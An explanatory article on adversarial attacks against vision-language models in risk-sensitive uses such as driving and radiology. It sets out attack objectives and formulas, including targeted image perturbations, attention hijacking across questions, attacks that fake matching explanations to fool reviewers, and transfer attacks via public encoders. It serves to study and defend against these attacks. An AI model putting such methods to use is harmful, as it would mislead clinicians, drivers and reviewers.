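# Security vulnerabilities of vision-language models in risk-sensitive decisions, and what they mean for deployment

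## Vision-language models, attention and adversarial inputs

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model, pretrained on images and text together, that takes an image and a question and returns an answer. Given a street photograph and the question "What colour is the traffic light?", it might return "red". The same model can caption a photograph, read a chart or describe an X-ray. Like older image classifiers, it is vulnerable to attackers, who can often change its answer by altering the image, sometimes by amounts too small for a person to notice.

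A decision is risk-sensitive when a wrong answer can cause serious harm, as with a diagnosis or a braking command, but not a caption on a holiday photo. By late 2026, companies were building vision-language models into systems that make or inform such decisions.

Waymo's driverless cars plan their path with a decoder that takes input from two components, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are physically clear, for example, the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and adds that a vision-language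 model by itself reacts too slowly and has too weak a sense of space to steer a car from moment to moment. A separate onboard layer checks every trajectory before the car follows it.

In medicine, the closest counterparts are programs that draft radiology reports. They take an X-ray and write report text, which is the work of a vision-language model, whatever their makers call them. Aidoc's First Read, which generates preliminary report text from chest X-rays, has a breakthrough device designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale. First Read was still in development in June 2026 and would cover more than 100 findings, Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for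 AI that reads chest X-rays*. Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own report-drafting software that November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The FDA has cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth, but that tool detects and locates suspected abnormalities rather than drafting reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

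### One image and one question

*ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) introduces a model simple enough to follow from input to output. For example, the input could be a street photograph of 384 by 640 pixels and the question "What does the sign require?"

ViLT first cuts the photograph into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 12 rows of 20, or 240 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 3,072 numbers. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix and gets a vector of 768 numbers, then adds another vector that encodes where in the image the patch was. In symbols,

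$$\bar v = [v_{\text{class}};\; v_1V;\; \dots;\; v_NV] + V^{\text{pos}},$$

where $v_i$ is the list of pixel values in patch $i$, $V$ is the learned matrix, $V^{\text{pos}}$ holds the position vectors and $v_{\text{class}}$ is one extra learned vector at the front. The question goes through a similar step. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a 768-number vector for each. ViLT then joins the two lists into one sequence and passes it through twelve layers.

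Up to this point no patch has had any influence on any word. Attention supplies it. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, give the computation in its plainest form. Take one vector $x$, say the vector for the word "sign", and a set of context vectors $y_j$, say the patches. The layer computes a matching score $a_j$ between $x$ and each $y_j$, turns the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum:

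$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j.$$

"Attention" here refers to the weights $\alpha_j$, the proportions in which a model combines information from different patches and words. The weights always add up to one, so a larger weight for one patch leaves less for the rest. With three patches whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the middle score from 1 to 3 changes them to about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The first patch's share of the output falls by more than half, even though the patch itself hasn't changed. Real layers run several such computations in parallel, and a patch can influence the answer by many routes. Researchers who want to know which patches mattered therefore usually compute an attention relevance score, which estimates the influence of a patch or word by combining the weights with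 their gradients.

After the twelfth layer, ViLT feeds the first vector in the sequence to a small network that scores 3,129 possible answers. ViLT then returns the one with the highest score.

### From answer lists to written answers

That last step makes ViLT a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers. For VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs, the list usually had 3,129 answers. LXMERT also chooses from a list. Tan and Bansal pretrained it with 9,500 candidate answers, which covered roughly 90% of the questions in their data.

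ViLT and LXMERT combine image and text differently. ViLT is a single-stream model, which puts image patches and words in one sequence and processes them together in every layer. LXMERT is a dual-stream model. It processes the words in nine layers and the image in five separate ones, then combines them in five cross-attention layers, where words and parts of the image attend to each other. Instead of patches, LXMERT uses 36 objects that an object detector picks out of each photograph. It receives a vector and a position for each object, so it gets no direct input from the rest of the image.

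In Tan and Bansal's LXMERT paper, a language-only baseline with no access to the image scored 44.3% on the VQA test, against 72.5% for LXMERT. The baseline reached 66.8% on yes-or-no questions. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the right part of the image, or used the image at all.

Current vision-language models generate their answers as text. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes their common design as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. In Qwen3-VL, for example, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small two-layer network, the merger, compresses each 2-by-2 block of vectors into a single visual token of the size the language model expects (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In the related Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the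 embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3-VL's encoder starts from a published one, SigLIP-2, and such reuse can help an attacker who prepares an attack on one model and tries it on another.

The language model then produces the answer $t_1, \dots, t_n$ one token at a time, with a probability for each next token that depends on the visual tokens $v$, the question $q$ and whatever it has already written:

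$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v, q).$$

A vision-language model can write free text, such as a paragraph of radiology findings, rather than choose from a fixed list of answers. An early wrong token can therefore lead to errors in later ones. The newer Qwen3.5 still inserts visual tokens into the text stream, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes, but three out of four layers use linear attention, which requires less compute, and only the fourth uses full attention.

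### Small features

The important feature is the part of the input that determines the correct answer, such as a lesion in a scan or a stop sign in a street photograph. It is often small. ViLT divides a 384-by-640-pixel photograph into 240 patches, and a sign 30 pixels wide touches at most four of them, under 2% of the image. At every layer, the other patches also receive attention weight, which leaves less for those four.

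Models lose such details even with no attacker present. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) tested questions about text in photographs and found that accuracy was lower for the smallest answer regions than for the largest, by 24 percentage points for BLIP-2 and 11 for LLaVA-1.5. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, ran a comparable test on seven much newer models, with 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Some detail is lost before the model receives the image, because online services shrink large images to fit their limits. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8000-by-6000 drone photograph reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. When Vohra and Xu cut each photograph into up to nine tiles and sent them with an overview, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 83.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shrinking explains only part of the problem, since Sonnet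 gained 5.3 points even on photographs it had received at full size.

The models did not always express doubt when they were wrong. Vohra and Xu looked at the questions that each model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a confident wrong answer in 43% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 5%. They used no medical images and ran every model at a low reasoning setting, so the rates may not carry over to a hospital. But deployers should not assume that a model will flag a missing detail, and the stated confidence of at least some vendors' models is a poor indicator of error.

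### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers showed the effect on spam filters as early as 2004. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports that in 2013 two groups independently found that gradients, the quantities used to train a model, could also be used to attack it. One of the groups coined the term "adversarial example".

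The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it for image classifiers; with a question $q$ added, it reads

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, q,\, y).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta$ the change to the image. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. For a model that writes its answers, $L$ is typically the negative logarithm of the product above, evaluated at the correct answer. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the limit the attacker sets on that change. The attacker looks for the image that makes the correct answer least likely, among all images that differ from the original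 by no more than $\varepsilon$ at any pixel.

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss responds to each pixel value. If each value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This gives $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$ and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a colour image of 384 by 640 pixels, that sum has 737,280 terms, so even very small contributions can add up to enough to change the model's output. An attacker cannot adjust text this gradually, because words are discrete.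 Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, accordingly treat the continuous, high-dimensional image input as the main weakness that vision adds to a language model.

A single step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method. It relies on the loss being roughly linear, which stops being true as one moves away from the original image. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

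$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, q, y))\bigr).$$

From the current image $x^t$, move each pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Then apply the projection $\Pi$, which pulls back any value that has strayed outside the permitted set $x+\mathcal S$, meaning further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer; the name refers to descent on its negative.)

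Nobody can guarantee that projected gradient descent finds the worst image within the budget for a large network. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the result is evidence about those networks. More generally, a stronger attack may still succeed when projected gradient descent fails.

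Budgets usually appear as fractions of 255, because a standard image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range and lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128. At 16/255, about 6%, the range is 104 to 136. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker may change all of them at once. The budget is a rough proxy for whether the image looks the same to a person, and it does not cover attacks that make large changes to a small area. Vassilev and colleagues describe two such attacks, in which printed eyeglass frames misled face recognition and stickers misled a road-sign classifier.

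### Access, goals and two metrics

Projected gradient descent uses a gradient that can only be computed with the target model's weights. Attacks made with access to the weights are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to send images and read the answers. Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to a commercial service, but researchers still study white-box attacks because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, they test a system against a worst-case adversary.

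Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong answer and maximises the loss, as above. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the answer in advance and minimises the loss for that answer, $L(\theta, x+\delta, q, y_{\text{target}})$. For a chest X-ray with a visible tumour, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model names some other disease, but a radiologist would probably still look at the scan again. A targeted attack might aim for "no abnormality", in which case perhaps nobody would look again.

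Nearly every study reports adversarial accuracy and attack success rate. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its stated goal. Both the goal and the denominator vary between studies, so the same experiment can produce different success rates. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an attack turns 60 of those answers wrong and leaves the other 20 questions wrong. Adversarial accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75% if the study counts only the 80 questions the model first got right, and 60% if it counts all 100. If the goal was one particular wrong answer and the attack produced it on 24 of the 80, the rate is 30%.

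Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small photographs, and its accuracy was 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box attacks they had prepared on other networks. Readers can learn very little from such a percentage without the model version, the attack budget, and the attacker's access and goal. Even with those details, the percentage doesn't measure how much harm the wrong answers would do.

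## Attacks that redirect attention to change the answer

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, fooled two question-answering models, MCB and N2NMN, that computed an attention map over the image before answering. Their white-box, targeted attack succeeded every time against both models on 100 hand-picked combinations of image, question and wrong answer, and about 95% of the time on 30,000 random combinations. Attention had seemed a possible protection because a model that first locates the relevant part of an image might be harder to fool than one that classifies the whole image at once, and adversarial images made for classifiers had failed against some object detectors.

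Xu and colleagues altered a photograph that contained a stop sign and a street sign. Both models focused on the stop sign in the original, but in the altered copies they focused on the street sign and named a one-way sign instead. Attention shifted even though the attack's objective was only to raise the probability of the answer the researchers wanted.

The attack rarely worked when the attacker's chosen answer did not fit the question, such as a number in reply to a question about colour. In these cases, the success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. This limit does little to reduce the danger, since a plausible wrong answer is more dangerous than an absurd one.

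### The Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack

In *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced an attention-based white-box attack called the Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack. It estimates which parts of the image and which words supported the correct answer, then concentrates on changing those. They tested it on four models that choose from a fixed list of answers: the single-stream ViLT and VisualBERT, and the dual-stream LXMERT and VLE.

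The estimate is an attention relevance score. For a single-stream model with $n$ layers, it is

$$\hat A = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(A_i \odot \nabla A_i)^+\bigr]_{\text{norm}}.$$

Here $A_i$ holds the attention weights in layer $i$, and the gradients $\nabla A_i$ measure how strongly the answer's score responds to each weight. $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. A patch with a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.1 gets 0.03, while a patch with a weight of 0.10 and a gradient of 0.8 gets 0.08, so the second patch counts for more despite receiving a third of the attention. The superscript $+$ discards negative products, which come from patches that counted against the answer, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the layer's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. Multiplying the layers together tracks indirect influence, since a patch may affect a word in layer 3 and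 that word may affect the answer in layer 9. For dual-stream models, Guan and colleagues add a cross-attention term, which captures how the image and text influence each other.

To attack the image, they weight the model's internal image features by these scores and compute a loss from the result:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AFIA}}\bigl(\hat A \odot f(x', q)\bigr).$$

In this formula, $x'$ is the altered image, $q$ is the question, and $f$ is the features from the model's last layer; AFIA stands for "attention feature importance attack". Projected gradient descent then adjusts the pixels for 40 steps. Features with high relevance dominate the loss, so the attack mainly affects those that supported the correct answer. An ordinary attack uses a loss on the answer alone and relies on its gradient to locate the parts of the image that matter.

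Words are discrete, so attacking the question requires a different method from attacking the image. The attack ranks the question's words by relevance and starts with the most relevant. It uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to generate substitutes that fit the sentence, then looks for one that makes the vision-language model answer incorrectly. It can replace up to three words. A filter removes antonyms, and a similarity threshold is meant to keep the new question close to the original. The joint attack applies both methods to the same image and question.

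Guan and colleagues used 5,000 questions from VQAv2. The table gives their attack success rates as a percentage of the questions each model answered correctly before the attack.

| Model and image budget | Image only | Text only (up to 3 words) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, 8/255 | 57.98 | 50.95 | 85.52 |
| VisualBERT, 8/255 | 53.42 | 37.68 | 76.49 |
| LXMERT, 8/255 | 55.50 | 59.45 | 84.14 |
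| VLE, 8/255 | 52.83 | 66.49 | 80.50 |
| VLE, 14/255 | 68.06 | 66.49 | 88.27 |

The joint attack had its highest success rate, 68.06%, on VLE, but only because Guan and colleagues gave it a larger budget there. (The article's text gives this figure for LXMERT, but its results table lists it under VLE.) With a budget of 8/255, the attack worked less often on VLE than on ViLT or LXMERT. At 14/255, it reduced VLE's accuracy on all questions by 67.9 percentage points, to 9.7%.

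Most of the joint attack's strength seems to come from having two chances to cause an error, although the case for combining the two halves is that they reinforce each other. A rough check is to compare the joint attack's success rate with the rate expected if the halves worked independently. On ViLT, separate attacks with success rates of 57.98% and 50.95% would together succeed on about 79% of questions if they were independent, and the joint attack reached 86%. On VLE at the larger budget, the expected rate is 89%, slightly more than the 88% observed.

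The relevance scores also add limited benefit. Guan and colleagues compared their attack with simpler pairings of standard image and word-replacement attacks. The best pairing reached 80.69% on ViLT and 80.70% on VLE, and the new attack scored about 5 and 8 points higher. On LXMERT, plain projected gradient descent with BERT-based word replacement reached 94.34%, well above the new attack's 80.20% in that comparison.

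The second test was spatial reasoning, with 1,000 pairs of an image and a statement about where objects are, such as whether a keyboard is to the right of a phone. VLE was left out because there was no suitable version. At 8/255, changing the image alone succeeded on 38.37% of pairs for ViLT, 37.20% for LXMERT and 26.86% for VisualBERT. The joint attack reached 59.30%, 53.97% and 53.00%. For LXMERT this was worse than changing the words alone, which reached 59.73%, although the article concludes that attacking both inputs consistently works better. The joint rates are also less impressive than they look, because the statements are either true or false and an attack that only reduced the model to guessing would succeed about half the time. Disrupting the relevant features was not enough in this task, and joint success rose to between 86% and 92% only when the attack also targeted the answer,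 through an added term for the distance from the correct label.

Guan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness. But they compared four models that also differ in image encoder, training and how they combine image and text, so a link would be hard to detect. The finding is therefore weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### From car doors to risk-sensitive decisions

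Guan and colleagues also claim that the attack "significantly influences risk-sensitive decisions". Their evidence is a picture of relevance scores before and after an attack. The scores first highlight the doors of a car, then other parts of the car, and the model's answer after the attack is wrong. This is consistent with the attack drawing the model away from the important feature. But the photographs in VQAv2 show everyday scenes, and no serious decision depends on the answers. Guan and colleagues mention robotics and autonomous driving as uses for vision-language models but test neither. Other attacks do target riskier tasks. MedFocusLeak shifts attention in medical images, and other attacks shift it in driving models.

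There is also reason to doubt Guan and colleagues' inference that people could hardly tell the altered questions from the originals. They based it on ratings by five undergraduates, all native English speakers, who scored 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions for meaning and grammar on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the model under attack, the averages ran from 0.42 to 0.60 for meaning and from 0.40 to 0.56 for grammar. Scores this close to the middle of the scale do not support the inference, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that some replacement words looked out of place.

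Low scores for meaning also cast doubt on the success rates. If a replacement turned "What colour are the doors?" into "What colour are the walls?", a different answer would be correct, but the study would still count the attack as successful. The image-only rates avoid this problem, so they are the safer guide to how far these models could be misled when the question stays the same.

### One image, many questions

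Guan and colleagues prepared each attack for a known question, but someone who plants an altered image often cannot know what another person will ask about it. An image prepared against "Is there a fracture?" is less useful to an attacker if the model answers correctly when given the prompt "Describe the findings." Researchers are therefore interested in attacks that transfer across questions, where the same image produces the attacker's answer whatever the wording.

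Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced the problem as "cross-prompt transferability" in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*. They tried to make models that generate text answer with the single word "unknown". On OpenFlamingo-9B, with a budget of 16/255, an image prepared with one question produced this answer on 22% of test prompts, which included questions, classification tasks and caption requests. Preparing the image with ten prompts at once raised this to 62%. Using more than ten helped very little.

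Their own method, CroPA, reached 74%. It adds an opponent:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\,\max_{\delta_q}\; L\bigl(f(x+\delta_x,\; q+\delta_q),\, T\bigr).$$

The change to the image, $\delta_x$, lowers the loss for the target text $T$, while a second change, $\delta_q$, shifts the vectors that represent the question to raise that loss. The image perturbation therefore has to work even with the most difficult nearby version of each question. Luo and colleagues drop $\delta_q$ once the image is ready and test with ordinary prompts. They found that the nearest word to each shifted vector was always the original word, so the method covers variations that no list of written questions could supply. This may be why it beats adding more prompts.

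Success still depended on the task, at 98% for questions about the specific image but 34% for captions. The perturbations were nearly useless on models with a very different architecture, or when the image changed along with the prompt.

### Attention Hijacking

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why some altered images still work when the question changes and others do not. They ran a plain projected gradient descent attack on InternVL-2.5-8B, an open model that writes its answers, and tracked how much the answer tokens attended to the image and to the question. As the attack progressed, some attention heads in the middle layers shifted towards the image. This pattern was still there when the finished image worked with a new question, but had broken down when the image failed.

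That is only a correlation, but it suggested an objective. For each answer token $y$, in layer $l$ and head $h$, Wang and colleagues compute the average attention weight on an image token and divide it by the average weight on a question token:

$$\rho_y^{(l,h)} = \frac{\bar A^{(l,h)}_{\text{img}\to y}}{\bar A^{(l,h)}_{\text{txt}\to y} + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They then penalise every ratio below a threshold $r$ and add the penalty to the usual loss for the target answer:

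$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}} + \lambda \sum_{(l,h)}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(0,\; r-\rho_y^{(l,h)}\bigr)^2.$$

This is a hinge penalty, which falls to zero at the threshold. With the chosen value of $r = 1.5$, a ratio of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.0, a ratio of 1.2 gives 0.09, and any ratio of 1.5 or more gives zero. Once a head's attention is weighted enough towards the image, that head adds no penalty and the optimisation works on the rest of the objective. Higher thresholds made the attack weaker, apparently because the attention requirement began to interfere with producing the target answer.

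The ratio compares averages per token, and an image usually has far more tokens than a question. With 256 image tokens and 20 question tokens, and ignoring attention to anything else, the question gets about 44% of the total attention weight at a ratio of 0.1 and about 5% at 1.5.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why this should help. The model picks its next token from a vector that includes a weighted sum over image tokens and another over question tokens. A new question changes the second sum by at most a multiple of the total attention on the question. Reducing that attention therefore limits how much a new wording can disturb the target answer. The argument relies on a local approximation and treats the rest of the vector as fixed, so it gives a reason to expect transfer but does not guarantee it.

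The tests covered four open models, with 100 images, a budget of 16/255 and five target answers, including "None." and a polite refusal to help. Each image came with its original question, five reworded versions and five unrelated questions from other images. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched the target character for character. In each cell below, the first percentage is for plain projected gradient descent and the second for Attention Hijacking.

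| Model | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2 → 98.0 | 52.0 → 86.0 | 23.8 → 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 92.8 → 97.8 | 34.1 → 97.1 | 3.5 → 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8 → 88.0 | 12.2 → 79.0 | 1.6 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 96.4 → 98.0 | 83.1 → 89.0 | 29.6 → 64.5 |

The effect was largest on InternVL-2.5, where a planted image went from almost never working with an unrelated question to almost always working. A smaller budget weakened the attack without stopping it. In a run with the refusal as the target, a budget of 4/255 still gave 73.6% success on unrelated questions. JPEG compression of the finished image cut that run's success at 16/255 from 99.6% to 62.0%.

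None of the five targets resembles a dangerous mistake. If a model answered a radiologist with "Hello, Good morning.", for example, the failure would be obvious. Another experiment came closer to a harmful error by using the target "No, there is nothing in the image" and testing with questions about whether particular objects were present in everyday photographs. With Attention Hijacking at 16/255, 95.6% of answers to new questions were wrong, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, compared with 39.6% for plain projected gradient descent and 22% for the unaltered photographs. An image that makes a model deny the presence of whatever it is asked about would be a serious problem in screening, though the rate may differ for medical scans.

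The attacker needs the target model's weights. Images prepared on InternVL-2.5 had little effect on the other three models, possibly because each model distributes attention differently across its layers and heads. All four models also predate the current generation.

### Cause or side effect?

Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, again on InternVL-2.5 with the refusal as the target. Removing the attention penalty cut the success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. On the original question, the attack succeeded every time with or without the penalty, and on reworded questions it still succeeded 90.7% of the time without it.

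So an attacker can get a wrong answer to a known question without deliberately moving attention. In the plain attack, question tokens kept the larger influence in most heads throughout optimisation, and only a few heads came to favour the image. The attack still had a 92.8% success rate on the question used to prepare the image.

A model can attend to the right patch and still give the wrong answer, because a layer's output, $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j$, depends on the patch vectors $y_j$ as well as the attention weights $\alpha_j$, and an attacker can change either. For example, altered pixels might make the vector for a stop sign resemble that of another sign.

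An attack can also shift attention without targeting it. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a perturbation prepared only against the image encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, it blurred the language model's attention and moved weight from important tokens to irrelevant ones. As with the stop sign in 2017, a picture of the displaced attention cannot show whether the displacement caused the model's failure or only accompanied it.

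The ablation is better evidence than such pictures, because Wang and colleagues changed one component and measured the result. But that component was a penalty in the attacker's objective, which could help in ways that have little to do with the final attention weights. The form of the penalty also seems to matter. A version that rewarded an ever-higher ratio, with no threshold, reached 93.3% on unrelated questions. Another version, which pushed all attention off the question and spread it evenly over the image, reached only 20.0%. It should have worked very well if attention to the question were the only obstacle to transfer. Perhaps the demand for an even spread made the optimisation too hard, or prevented the model from using the patches that carried the attack. A more direct test would keep the altered image, restore the original attention weights and check whether the correct answer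 returned.

Current evidence suggests that shifting the model's attention helps an attack keep working when the question changes, at least on InternVL-2.5. But an attack can cause a wrong answer without shifting attention, so a defence that only watched for unusual attention could miss attacks prepared for a single known question. In many products, the question is fixed and easy to guess.

### Whether attention maps show what a model used

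Developers often present attention maps as explanations, with a coloured overlay on the part of the input that supposedly produced the answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice, using small recurrent networks that classify text or answer questions about it. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance averaged about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that favoured the word "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged.

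Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this proves less than it seems to. Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of weights does not refute the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. They then passed the weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On hospital records of anaemia, however, the adversarial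 weights did just as well as the originals.

Both sides studied small text models, and they disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. Someone relying on a vision-language model needs to know whether a good-looking attention map means the answer is more likely to be correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this question on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL by comparing how concentrated the attention was with whether the answer was right. Across 3,090 examples the correlation was about zero (−0.012 for one measure and 0.001 for another), so sharply focused attention did not make an answer more trustworthy. Accuracy still depended on the patches that received the most attention, since hiding the top 30% lowered it by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma.

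A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs in which people had marked the evidence for the correct answer. The deeper layers of several model families attended much more to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When shown an animal with three legs, the model attended to the legs but still miscounted them, probably because it had learned in training how many legs such an animal has.

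These errors happened without an attacker, and they make a heatmap centred on a lesion weak evidence that the model has read the lesion correctly. Attention does carry some information about errors, though a person is unlikely to see it in a coloured overlay. When Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on attention from all 32 layers of a model, it partly separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used one layer's internal vectors scored 0.956.

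An attacker can also change the heatmap overlay without changing the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) does this by altering images given to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image and whose image encoder many vision-language models reuse. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the heatmap highlighted the background. The attack's objective pulls the vectors of selected patches towards a text the attacker has chosen, while keeping the vector for the whole image close to its original label.

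The measured changes were smaller than in that example. The study compares the highest-ranked patches before and after the attack, calculating overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. The lowest overlap was 0.450, on ImageNet, so roughly 62% of the top patches were still the same. On the Flickr30k photographs, overlap ranged from 0.727 to 0.867, so most of the heatmap stayed where it was. These maps show the similarity between patches and text, not attention weights. The study shows that an attacker can partly separate one common type of explanation from the prediction it accompanies, but leaves open how easily the same could happen to attention maps in models that write their answers.

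*JECA^2* (2026) describes an attack designed to produce a wrong answer with a matching explanation, so a human reviewer doesn't get the warning that a misplaced heatmap beside a correct answer would give. It targets forensic vision-language models, which judge whether someone has tampered with an image and explain the verdict. The attack changes the verdict to "authentic" and steers the model's focus from the tampered region to harmless decoys, so that the written explanation will support the false verdict. It measures focus with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap, which the paper treats only as a convenient proxy for what happens inside the model. The attacker doesn't need to know whether heatmaps are faithful, as long as the explanation convinces the reader.

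## What an attacker needs to know or control

The attacks by Guan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues require the target model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their commercial models. But an attacker without the weights can use a similar public model to prepare an image, or estimate the gradient from the target's replies. Someone who can influence the training data, or a component the developer downloads, can plant an error before anyone uses the model.

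### Attacks prepared on public encoders

In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises an image on a surrogate model and then submits it to the target. The surrogate is usually an image encoder from the CLIP family. CLIP models are trained on captioned web images to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

The attacker picks two pictures. People will see the source image, say a dog on a lawn. The goal image shows what the model should report instead, say a child eating cake. The attack then changes the source image, within the budget, so that its vectors move towards those of the goal image:

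$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\bigl(f_j(x+\delta),\; f_j(x_{\text{goal}})\bigr).$$

Here $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the surrogate encoders, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The formula doesn't include a question or a language model. A vision-language model describes whatever its image encoder passes on, so if the target's encoder also places the altered dog image near the cake, the model will describe a child eating cake.

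Developers pretrain most image encoders on similar web pictures, which is the usual explanation for why a private encoder represents images much as a public one does. Each encoder also has its own quirks, and a perturbation that exploits those will fail on other encoders. Optimising against several encoders at once favours changes that all of them represent similarly.

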